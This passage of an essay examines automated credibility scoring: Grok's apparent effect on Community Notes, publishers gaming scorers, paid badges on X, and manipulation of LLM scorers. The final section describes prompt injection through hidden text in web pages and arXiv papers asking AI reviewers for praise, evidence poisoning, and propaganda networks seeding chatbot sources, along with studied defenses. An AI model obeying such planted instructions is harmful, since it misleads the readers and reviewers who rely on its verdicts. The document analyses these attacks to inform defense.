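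A labeled feed could produce both skepticism and implied truth, which have opposite effects on how much readers trust unlabeled posts. A warning on one post may make the posts around it look checked, while constant talk of misinformation makes everything look doubtful. An operator therefore can't judge a label only by how readers respond to the posts that carry it.

### Whether Grok displaced Community Notes

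AI labels could also reduce the number of human checks if people feel less need to write or request them. Grok joined conversations on X on March 7, 2025. NBC News counted nearly 120,000 Community Notes written that January and fewer than 60,000 in May (*Use of X's Community Notes has plummeted in 2025, data shows*, 2025).

Indicator, an independent news site, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that tries to isolate Grok's effect. Zhou and Hou used the three months before the launch to project what would have happened without Grok. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also noticed the drop and speculated that LLMs may replace notes more than complement them, but said their own paper gives no evidence that Grok caused the drop.

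Timing alone can't settle the question, because other things changed too. NBC's monthly counts began falling in February, before Grok's launch and in the same month that Musk said, without evidence, that governments were gaming the system. X attributed the decline to world events, since 2024 had been full of elections, and said it was changing its algorithm so that fewer posts needed notes. In May, technical faults made notes disappear from the site. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, report that the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level during the outage. NBC therefore compared a record month with one that had an outage. Zhou and Hou's baseline has a similar weakness, because it covers both the January peak and the start of the decline, and a projection from such a short, uneven period could easily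 be wrong.

Community Notes was also losing contributors well before Grok arrived. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 46% of contributors who started in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, compared with 40% of those who started in the second half. The share of notes that X published had been declining since May 2024. Grok could still have sped up the existing decline.

Bobek and colleagues examined whether Grok displaces Community Notes on individual posts. Among 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, those with more Grok prompts were not significantly more or less likely to attract a note request or a published note. They concluded that the two systems mostly run in parallel. But every post in this analysis had at least one Grok prompt, so it can't show what would have happened with none. It would also miss volunteers who stopped writing notes because Grok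 seemed to make them unnecessary. X could test this by hiding the Grok button from randomly chosen contributors and comparing how many notes they wrote with how many other contributors did.

Readers who see Grok's verdict on a post usually have no Community Note to compare it with. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that 84.4% had no Community Note of any kind. Only 968 displayed one, and 55 of those notes appeared before anyone asked Grok about the post. Grok typically replied in about a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question.

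Much of the delay in showing notes on X comes after they are written, while they wait for approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. When someone did write a note, the first one came before the first Grok question 45.5% of the time. X could show notes sooner by requiring less agreement, but that would weaken the feature that distinguishes them from a single scorer's verdict.

Note counts have since become a poor measure of human effort. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The total could therefore recover while people continue to leave. If the AI writers and Grok tend to make the same mistakes, such a recovery would also protect less against shared error than one would expect from the total.

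### When software follows the score

Readers can't choose to ignore a ranking decision they never see, as they can with a label. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021) describes how platforms can feed fact-checks into algorithms that show disputed content to fewer people. Demotion limits a falsehood's spread even among people who distrust fact-checkers, but a mistaken fact-check also takes full effect, even if readers would have ignored it as a label.

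Suppose a scorer labels a true post false, and 10,000 people would normally see it. If they respond to the label as DeVerna's participants did, about 1,275 fewer will believe the post. If the platform instead cuts the post's reach by 80%, 8,000 people never see it, so they can't notice the mistake, look for better evidence or defend the post in a reply. Readers may learn to disregard bad flags, but a ranking algorithm keeps using them until somebody changes it.

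Fixed cutoffs make small errors more harmful. If a scorer overlooked an outlet's ownership page and lowered the outlet's score from 82.5 to 75, readers would still see "Generally Credible" on NewsGuard's scale. But an advertiser whose software buys space only on sites scoring above 80 would drop the outlet. The outlet might lose much of its income because of an error that few readers would care about.

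A platform could limit this damage by demoting posts in proportion to the scorer's confidence and sending doubtful cases to human reviewers. It could also tell authors when a score has reduced their reach. Authors have the strongest reason to contest a mistake and often know where the evidence is, but if they see only a fall in views, they may assume that readers weren't interested.

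## How publishers and writers adapt to a score

A publisher who wants a better credibility score can report more carefully, or can game the score by changing the things the scorer measures without improving the quality they are meant to reflect. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as neither dishonest nor against the rules, which separates it from deceptive attacks on a scorer. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well, and uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents can then fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

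Goodhart's law applies again here, because the number of books stops being a good guide once admission depends on it. The equivalent for news outlets might be named authors, plenty of links and a corrections page. Careful outlets tend to have these, so a scorer that looks for them may do well until careless outlets add them too.

### The scorer moves first

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a game between a Jury, which here is the scorer, and a Contestant, here the publisher. Let $x$ stand for an outlet's features, meaning everything the scorer can observe about it. The correct verdict is $h(x)$, which is 1 if the outlet deserves to pass and −1 if it doesn't. The Jury publishes a rule $f$ that assigns 1 or −1 to any set of features. The Contestant sees the rule and can change its features from $x$ to $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$. Its best response is

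$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,[\,f(y) - c(x,y)\,]$$

Going from −1 to 1 is worth 2, so a failing outlet changes its features whenever it can reach a passing set for less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict on the changed features to match the correct verdict on the original ones. Its payoff is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\,]$$

where $D$ describes how common each kind of outlet is. The highest payoff the Jury can reach, given that everyone responds this way, is the strategic maximum.

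*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example of how a scorer can plan for gaming. Applied to outlets, suppose that those with a quality of 50 or more deserve to pass, and that any outlet can game its score to be up to two points above its quality. A cutoff of 50 then passes every outlet with a quality of 48 or more. A cutoff of 52 gives every outlet the right verdict, because an outlet at 50 can reach it and an outlet at 49 can't. But good outlets between 50 and 52 then have to game the score to pass.

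Outlets differ in what they can afford to fake, which makes the best scoring rule much harder to find. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for when each set of features has its own price, as books do. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no fast method is known and probably none exists.

The researchers also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The method relied less on features that spammers can easily change. A spammer can write a longer review, but removing the web address defeats the purpose of the spam. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the researchers had misjudged how hard the features were to change. But the researchers calculated spammers' responses rather than observing them, and real spammers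 may find tricks that the 15 features in the test don't cover.

### An illustration with two ingredients

A small example with invented numbers shows how much of a score can come from appearance. Suppose that

$$\text{Score} = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

where $a$ is an outlet's real accuracy, $b$ is its surface polish, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights the scorer gives them. Accuracy costs the outlet $2a^2$ and polish costs $b^2/2$, so polish is cheaper. An outlet that maximizes its score minus its costs chooses

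$$a = \frac{w_1}{4}, \qquad b = w_2$$

With both weights at 1, it chooses $a = 0.25$ and $b = 1$, for a score of 1.25, and 80% of that comes from polish. If the scorer cuts $w_2$ to 0.2, polish falls to 0.2 and contributes 0.04 of a score of 0.29, or about 14%.

Polish distorts the ranking when outlets have different costs. If every outlet had these costs, polish would raise all scores equally. For a content farm, though, accuracy might cost twice as much and polish half as much. With both weights at 1, the farm chooses an accuracy of 0.125 and a polish of 2, and its score of 2.125 beats the more accurate outlet's 1.25. With $w_2$ at 0.2, the farm scores 0.205 and the more accurate outlet wins with 0.29.

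Lowering the weight on polish corrects the ranking but doesn't make anyone more accurate, since $a$ stays at 0.25. Raising $a$ requires rewarding accuracy more. Doubling $w_1$ would double $a$, but only if the scorer can measure accuracy, and a scorer that could do so would have had little reason to use polish.

### When adapting improves the content

Responding to a score isn't always wasteful. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can make people put their effort into what the evaluator wants. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Students can raise both grades by studying, or raise only one by cheating on the test or copying the homework.

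Say an hour of studying adds two points to each grade, while an hour of cheating adds three to the test and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating wins by three points to two. If both count equally, an hour of studying is worth four points and the alternatives are worth three, so students do best by studying even though it is never the quickest way to raise either grade. In general, a suitable pair of weights exists whenever

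$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_H}{c_H} \geq 1$$

where $s_T$ and $s_H$ are the points that an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, and $c_T$ and $c_H$ are the points that an hour of cheating or copying adds. Here the sum is 4/3. If studying added only one point to each, the sum would be 2/3 and no weights would work. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that a more complicated formula wouldn't help. If any rule that never penalizes better results can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

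The best measures for a credibility score are those that good reporting improves together but tricks can improve only one at a time. NewsGuard's criteria partly fit this description. A site scores 22.5 if it publishes falsehoods, gathers information carelessly, never corrects errors, and hides its owners, editors, authors and advertising. It can raise its score to 47.5 by disclosing those four things, without making any article more accurate. Readers benefit from knowing who owns the site, but someone who takes the score as a measure of accuracy would think the articles had improved.

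### Writing for search engines and AI answers

Publishers have adapted to automated evaluation for decades through search engine optimization, which means changing pages so that they rank higher in search results. A newer version, generative engine optimization, tries to get AI answers to cite a page. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out the motive: a page that isn't cited in an answer has no chance of a visit from it. Like a credibility scorer, an AI system that chooses sources decides which pages to rely on, although it doesn't issue credibility scores.

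*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of how to make pages more prominent in AI-generated answers. The founding study gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries, after changing one of the five pages. It then measured that page's share of the answer, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations raised the share from 19.3% to 27.2%, and the industry's promise of gains of "up to 40%" comes from this relative increase. Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2%, though the experiment did not require the statistics to be true. Repeating keywords, an old search engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

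These gains apply only to a page the AI system is already reading, and later tests were much less favorable. C-SEO Bench tried various methods in several subject areas and found a significant benefit in three of 54 combinations. The benefits shrank as more competitors used the same method, as expected, since the pages behind an answer can't all increase their share of it. SAGEO Arena, which also simulated the search that comes before the answer, found that rewriting the body of a page made it harder for the search to find and reduced its final citations by about 6%.

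In the largest of these studies, *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about home internet and business software every day for 90 days, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. In the home internet data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18.1% more citations, and pages with an author box got 14.9% more. But both advantages disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website. The advantages arose because popular sites use these features more. Question blocks, for example, appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of sites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter.

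Publishers who copy these features are therefore making changes that neither improve their pages nor earn them citations. Of the page properties Chen and Koudas tested, the only ones reliably linked to citations were how closely a page's title and paragraphs matched the questions people ask. Page properties explained 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT citations between pages on the same site, while how often and how high ChatGPT's own search ranked a page explained 32%. These results show associations, not causes, and come from small, inexpensive models answering commercial questions, so they may not carry over to news.

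Fame is also hard to fake, which protects the ranking from some gaming but gives new outlets few ways to rise. Among pages in the same position in its search results, ChatGPT had 1.6 times the odds of citing a page if its model already recommended the website from memory. A new outlet can't gain that advantage by improving its pages.

A page can be relevant and readable without being credible. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines, Google and Bing. The pages the AI engines cited were easier to read, with an average US school grade level of 14.6 compared with 18.2 for the traditional engines, but the sites weren't more credible overall by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. A publisher who adapted perfectly to these AI engines would write more clearly, which is good for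 readers, but would have no extra reason to check facts.

### Paid badges on X

Twitter's blue checkmark once meant that an account belonged to the actor or journalist it named. After Musk bought the company, anyone could get one by paying for a subscription. In *Renting credibility*, an article for the European consumer organization BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) object that the badge's meaning changed while its appearance stayed the same. Readers who trusted the old badge could not tell the difference by looking at it.

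A price filters accounts badly because it is the same for everyone. If a badge costs $100 a year and would earn a local reporter $60 and a scammer $2,000, only the scammer buys it. An identity check takes an honest person a few minutes, but an impostor may be unable to pass it. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues' model, a useful signal has to be harder to obtain for those who don't deserve it.

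On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the fine to X's checkmark and the rest to failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found the checkmark deceives users and exposes them to more scams, including impersonation. The law prohibits deceptive design, so the Commission objected to what the checkmark led people to believe, and X could still sell subscriptions.

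X's response changed little. Its European users now see the word "Premium" where they used to see "verified", and X's help page explains that the badge means a paid subscription, not an identity check. The page adds, "It's business as usual." In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the other two problems (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X is still challenging the fine in court, and the US government applied in September to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

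Even without selling anything, a credibility scorer could mislead readers by loosening its criteria while keeping the same colors and labels. Readers would go on trusting a "green" outlet as much as before. A new label would at least warn them that the criteria had changed.

### What a score can discourage

Even honest publishers may change what they publish because of a credibility score. Suppose a newspaper runs 80 routine stories and 20 investigations, and a scorer finds serious errors in 1% of the routine stories and 15% of the investigations. The paper's accuracy is 96.2%. If it stops investigating, its accuracy rises to 99% even though its remaining stories are no more accurate than before, and readers lose 17 sound investigations along with three flawed ones. The politicians in Mattozzi and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they made fewer false statements and a larger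 share of unverifiable ones.

An even easier way to raise a score is to delete old statements. A pundit who got 60 of 100 predictions right can delete 20 of the wrong ones and show a record of 75%. But a scorer that penalizes all deletions would also punish a newspaper for taking down a false story. A better scorer would penalize an open correction less than a silent removal.

Rules about evidence affect which stories a newsroom pursues. Objection AI gives anonymous sources low weight, so a newspaper judged that way would score better by quoting a company's spokesperson than an anonymous employee who would be fired for speaking openly. Anonymous sources can mislead reporters, so some caution is reasonable. But the penalty falls most heavily on stories about powerful organizations, where few people dare to give their names.

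Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a related harm in child welfare, where the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that families may avoid public benefits they need if a screening tool counts using them as a sign of risk. Similarly, a scorer that treated each published correction as evidence of carelessness would discourage outlets from publishing corrections.

If short pages with clear headings and direct answers score best, publishers have a reason to write everything that way, and style gradually becomes more uniform. Chen and Koudas found that among pages ChatGPT's search had ranked equally, ChatGPT was more likely to cite shorter ones with more headings, and less likely to cite comparisons and discussion threads. A short page suits a question about a bus fare, but an essay that weighs evidence on both sides of a policy needs more room. A single dominant scorer would give every writer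 the same reason to keep such essays short.

### Testing the proposed remedies

Forethought's proposal to track who makes interesting claims is a counter-metric, an extra measure meant to catch the side effects of the main one. Kleinberg and Raghavan's numbers show when it could work. Suppose a week of research adds two points to a pundit's accuracy score and two to their interest score, a week of repeating safe facts adds three points to accuracy alone, and a week of provocation adds three to interest alone. Research then raises the pundit's combined score the most as long as each measure gets between one third and two thirds of the total weight. If accuracy gets 90% of the weight, a week of repeating safe facts earns 2.7 points, compared with 2 for research.

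So a token counter-metric is not enough, but a scorer that gives interest a third of the weight will seem strange to readers who expect it to measure trustworthiness. Publishing the two numbers separately might be better, though a platform that ranks posts would still have to combine them. The scorer also needs a measure of interest that provocation can't inflate too easily. If a week of provocation added seven points instead of three, no weights would make research the best choice.

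Scorers could also keep changing the test. Forethought proposes this for evaluations of AI systems, to stop developers from optimizing for fixed metrics, and the same reasoning applies to publishers. ChatGPT's search may already work this way by accident. Chen and Koudas found that it rewrites each question into new searches every time, and that two runs on the same day had only 2.7% of their searches in common. This makes it hard to tailor a page to a particular search. It also makes success unstable, so an honest publisher may not know why its citations fell. A scorer that changed its test that much couldn't show whether an outlet had improved since last year. Changing the sample of articles while keeping the criteria fixed would avoid most of this problem.

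Random deep checks look more promising, at least in theory. In the illustration with accuracy and polish, let the scorer investigate one outlet in ten thoroughly and replace its usual score with one based on accuracy alone. If the check gives accuracy the same weight as before, outlets reduce their polish from 1 to 0.9 and don't become any more accurate. If it gives accuracy ten times the weight, the expected score becomes

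$$0.9\,(a + b) + 0.1 \times 10a = 1.9a + 0.9b$$

and accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.475. Rare checks can therefore nearly double accuracy, provided that the result counts for far more than an ordinary score. Outlets also have to believe that the checks will happen. The letters that Nyhan and Reifler sent to legislators suggest that even a warning may have some effect.

The heavy weight given to investigations is also the main danger, because it multiplies any mistake the investigators make. Professional fact-checkers often disagree, so an outlet could suffer badly because of which one it was assigned. Cost is also a limit, since checking a tenth of the sources NewsGuard has rated would take 3,600 investigations per round, and each would have to go well beyond what an outlet can prepare for.

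Randomness can also reduce the reward for gaming near a cutoff. In the earlier example, looking two points better cost an outlet as much as a pass was worth. Suppose the scorer replaces the cutoff of 52 with a chance of passing that rises steadily from zero at 49 to 100% at 51. Each extra point in that range raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points. That increase is worth half as much as a pass, which is also what it costs to fake the point, so no outlet gains by faking it. However, about a quarter of the outlets within one point of 50 get the wrong verdict by chance. Publishing the underlying number instead of a pass or fail would avoid these random errors, but only if advertisers and platforms didn't add sharp cutoffs of their own.

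## Deliberate manipulation of a scorer

Unlike gaming, manipulation means deceiving a scorer into giving a false verdict, often about someone else's work. For example, a government might plant invented news reports for fact-checking bots to find. Giving accuracy more weight helps against gaming, but it doesn't help if the scorer checks accuracy against planted evidence.

### Where deception can enter

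Someone could make a scorer confirm the false claim that bus ridership doubled by changing the claim's wording, adding to the evidence the scorer finds, giving a bad source a good reputation, or writing text that addresses the model directly. If a scorer relies on crowds, people could also manipulate it by coordinating their ratings.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 38 attacks that change the claim and 13 that change the evidence. Fewer than a quarter of the attacks in the survey had a matching defense, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026). In laboratory tests reported in *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025), rewording false claims without changing their meaning often changed the verdicts of four automated fact-checkers, two of them commercial.

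Qazi and colleagues added fluent but false sentences to two collections of evidence that a system used to judge claims. These sentences made up 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of the other, but up to 35.2% of the evidence the system retrieved, because each was about a claim it had to judge. The system's F1 score fell by 1% to 15% on a test with three possible verdicts, and by 12% to 47% on a test with six.

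The larger drop is less alarming because the system's F1 score on the six-verdict test was only 0.28 before any contamination. The researchers also contaminated only the training evidence and gave the system clean evidence in the final test. The experiment shows that bad evidence can corrupt a scorer during training, but it is weaker evidence of how a few bad pages would affect an LLM that finds them while checking a post.

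A source can also misrepresent itself. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human-rights organization, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine uses dead soldiers in meat products, and asked models from five companies about them in three languages. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that all five models cited the foundation favorably. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers, endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6%, and discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions in another 30.9%.

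OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers, and Mistral said its consumer product adds safeguards to the raw model. Ordinary users may therefore have seen better answers. But the result fits the preference for official-looking institutions that Schuster and colleagues found.

A web page can also manipulate an LLM scorer with text addressed to the model. The LLM receives both its operator's instructions and the pages it has retrieved as text, so it can mistake a sentence on a page for an instruction. In March 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information (Lin, 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*).

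### The Pravda network dispute

Researchers disagree about the best-known case of suspected manipulation, the Pravda network. It is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate and republish pro-Russian material in bulk, and is unrelated to the rating site of the same name that Musk once proposed. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) said in a NewsGuard report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and was deliberately trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Others call this tactic "LLM grooming".

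NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three styles: innocent, leading and malign. This produced 450 answers. According to the text of the audit in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest. An earlier NewsGuard audit in June 2024 used false claims from fake local news sites and found a similar rate, 31.75% of 570 answers.

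Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, putting each question to each chatbot four times from each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

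The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. If the only pages about an alleged secret laboratory are on Pravda sites, a chatbot that searches for it will find those pages. The distribution of citations supports this explanation. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known falsehoods that major news organizations had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from the 320 answers to the other 10 questions, which were narrower and included five that the researchers took from NewsGuard.

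Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. Counting the flagged answers probably explains only a small part of the gap between 33% and 5%. In the 2024 audit, 29 of the 181 answers that NewsGuard counted against the chatbots carried a caution. If NewsGuard had not counted those 29, the rate would still have been 26.7%. The choice of questions and chatbots probably matters more, but 13 questions are too few to be conclusive.

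Both explanations can be true at once. Anyone who invents an event creates a data void, because reputable reporters have nothing to cover. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit such voids, but doubt that Pravda does so deliberately, since it copies popular and obscure stories alike. A false verdict misleads readers either way. The cause matters more to the operator, who might respond to targeting by blocking hostile sites but would need better sources to fill a void.

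Blocking the sites may not be enough if their material reaches a scorer through more reputable sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes had cited Pravda pages. Some notes cited the pages to support pro-Kremlin claims, and others to debunk such claims.

### Larger audits in 2026

Later audits used more questions, but their results vary just as widely. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticized earlier work for using small samples and not making clear how it chose its questions. Their software generates questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites, looked only at data voids. *LLM grooming,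 measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for a NATO-accredited research center, examines what four AI assistants told people about Latvia's parliamentary election. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, tested four chatbots in several European languages in 2025.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 Pravda claims, each asked three ways | Repeating the claim | 33.55% |
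| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 on Kremlin claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| ISD | Several topics, with neutral and biased wording | Citing Russian state-attributed sources | Nearly 18% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 on Ukraine | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| GDI | Contested claims in data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election | Citing hostile-state sources | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

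Much of the disagreement comes from what the auditors asked and counted. GDI's rates are high because it chose the hardest topics and counted answers that repeated a claim even if they included a warning. If we count only answers that presented the claim as true, the rates fall to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Mistral also gave inconsistent answers when GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village. They ranged from finding no evidence to stating it as fact.

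Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) uses a much larger sample, with nearly 90,000 answers from five models. It reports that agreement with Kremlin narratives was rarer still on ordinary questions about Ukraine, and that when models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they challenged it more than half the time. This is good evidence that most people asking about the war won't get propaganda.

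Data voids can't explain everything, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Most of these sources were openly Russian state media and institutions, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. The rate of hostile citations didn't rise as the election approached, so the researchers attribute them more to how assistants choose sources in Russian than to any coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. A scorer could therefore judge the same claim against very different evidence depending on the language of the post.

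Averages over ordinary questions probably understate the risk to fact-checking bots. People mostly ask these bots about doubtful posts, many of them new, and a new falsehood is likely to fall into a data void until somebody debunks it.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers have already tried to influence how AI tools judge their work. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained instructions telling AI tools to review them favorably. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Human readers couldn't see the instructions, but an LLM processing the file would read them. Peer reviewers are supposed to judge papers themselves, but many now use LLMs to help.

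Lin searched for similar instructions and found them in 18 papers. Most only requested a positive review or a recommendation to accept, while three listed strengths for the model to praise and trivial weaknesses for it to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint servers. The true number is probably higher, because authors can hide instructions in the version they submit to a conference and remove them before making the paper public.

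One author planned to withdraw a paper, and another defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defense because a fair trap would make the model do something noticeable that doesn't benefit the author, such as reviewing the wrong paper, but these instructions all asked for praise. The near-identical wording suggests that authors copied the instructions from one another, so some may not have thought carefully about what they were doing.

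The 18 papers show that people tried to manipulate a scorer, but they don't show whether it worked. In an experiment that Lin cites, inserted text raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. The success of such manipulation may therefore depend heavily on how the scorer's operator words the task.

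Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They found good evidence that authors can manipulate AI reviewers and that conferences have responded with new rules and checks, but much less evidence of how authors adapt afterwards. They also warn that tests with a fixed set of papers can make an AI reviewer look more reliable than it is, because real authors can run a paper through the reviewer, read its output and revise. A public scorer has the same problem, because anyone can query it as often as they like.

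Wang and colleagues caution that a rewrite that raises a paper's score without changing the science may have misled the reviewer or may simply be clearer. Hidden instructions are easier to classify as manipulation because they do nothing for a human reader.

### What defenses have achieved

Hidden text is one of the easier problems to detect. Lin recommends comparing the text in a file with the text that software reads from an image of the page. Words that appear only in the file are probably hidden. A credibility scorer could do the same with web pages, although this wouldn't catch a visible instruction.

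Bethany and Chiang found that simplifying a claim before checking it reduced the success of their rewording attack by up to 65%. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) match texts in six languages against a store of false headlines from the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact, and report that this detects disguised versions accurately. But they made their false test items from headlines already in the store, so the result applies only to new versions of known falsehoods.

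Bad evidence is harder to deal with, because a false page can look just like a true one. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, sorts defenses by the stage at which they act: retrieving documents, ranking them, writing an answer, or tracing a bad answer to its source. Several recent defenses act just after retrieval.

Qazi and colleagues' defense retrieves 20 sentences and discards the ten that fit worst with the others in meaning and vocabulary. It caught 70% to 86% of the false sentences and recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance on the six-verdict test, and it barely reduced performance when the evidence was clean. An older defense, which its developers had reported to be 94% accurate at detection, caught only 27% to 38% of these sentences. It had worked well on the clumsy text of earlier attacks but missed most of these more fluent falsehoods. The new defense could become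 similarly ineffective when attackers adapt to it.

*GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious groups of documents instead. It reduced the success of several attacks on six LLMs, but its developers acknowledge that a few planted documents may not form a recognizable group, and that honest documents that closely agree may look like a coordinated campaign. For example, fifty local newspapers that print the same news agency story could look much like fifty fake sites.

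Each method can therefore discard good evidence. A filter that removes outliers might drop the bus driver's post about broken ticket machines because it contradicts the official report, while a filter that removes close matches might drop the newspapers' reports because they resemble each other. An operator who used both would have to decide how much agreement is normal, which surely depends on whether the reports are about something like a bus fare or a war.

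Defenses can also be too cautious. A scorer that labels everything "unverified" never confirms a falsehood, but it is useless. *PRA-RAG* (2026) addresses this by minimizing successful attacks while keeping accuracy above a chosen minimum. It also calculates an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. This guarantee is valuable because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, but it doesn't cover instructions hidden in the text.

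The simplest defense is a list of banned sites. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude, and the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often with the list as without it (10 cases in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Other sites may have carried the same claims, in which case banning the original publisher would remove the name that might have warned readers.

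### The cost of reaching everyone

Centralization can make it cheaper for an attacker to mislead many readers. Suppose, hypothetically, that deceiving one scorer about a particular claim costs $100,000. If everyone uses that scorer, the attacker can reach every reader for that amount. If readers are instead split evenly among ten scorers that each require a separate $100,000 attack, reaching 60% of readers costs $600,000 and reaching all of them costs $1 million.

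The ten scorers lose this advantage if one attack works on all of them. Let $t$ be the probability that an attack designed for one scorer also works on any other. The average share of readers that a single $100,000 attack reaches is

$$R = \frac{1 + 9t}{10}$$

This is 10% if attacks never transfer, 55% if $t$ is 0.5, and 91% if $t$ is 0.9.

None of these studies measured $t$ for the large scorers now in use, but they suggest it depends on what the scorers share. A false page on the open web is available to all of them, and the fake human-rights group deceived models from five companies at least some of the time. Qazi and colleagues' false sentences lowered performance with both search models they tested. Different LLMs also tend to make the same mistakes, which should make transfer more likely.

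But manipulation that affects one AI system doesn't always affect others to the same extent. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links almost exclusively in Copilot's answers. In GDI's test, Claude and Mistral repeated contested claims equally often, but Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, while Mistral did so for only 20%. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini never cited Kremlin sites, Claude was best at correcting the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. A reader who compared answers from several of these systems would sometimes have noticed a problem.

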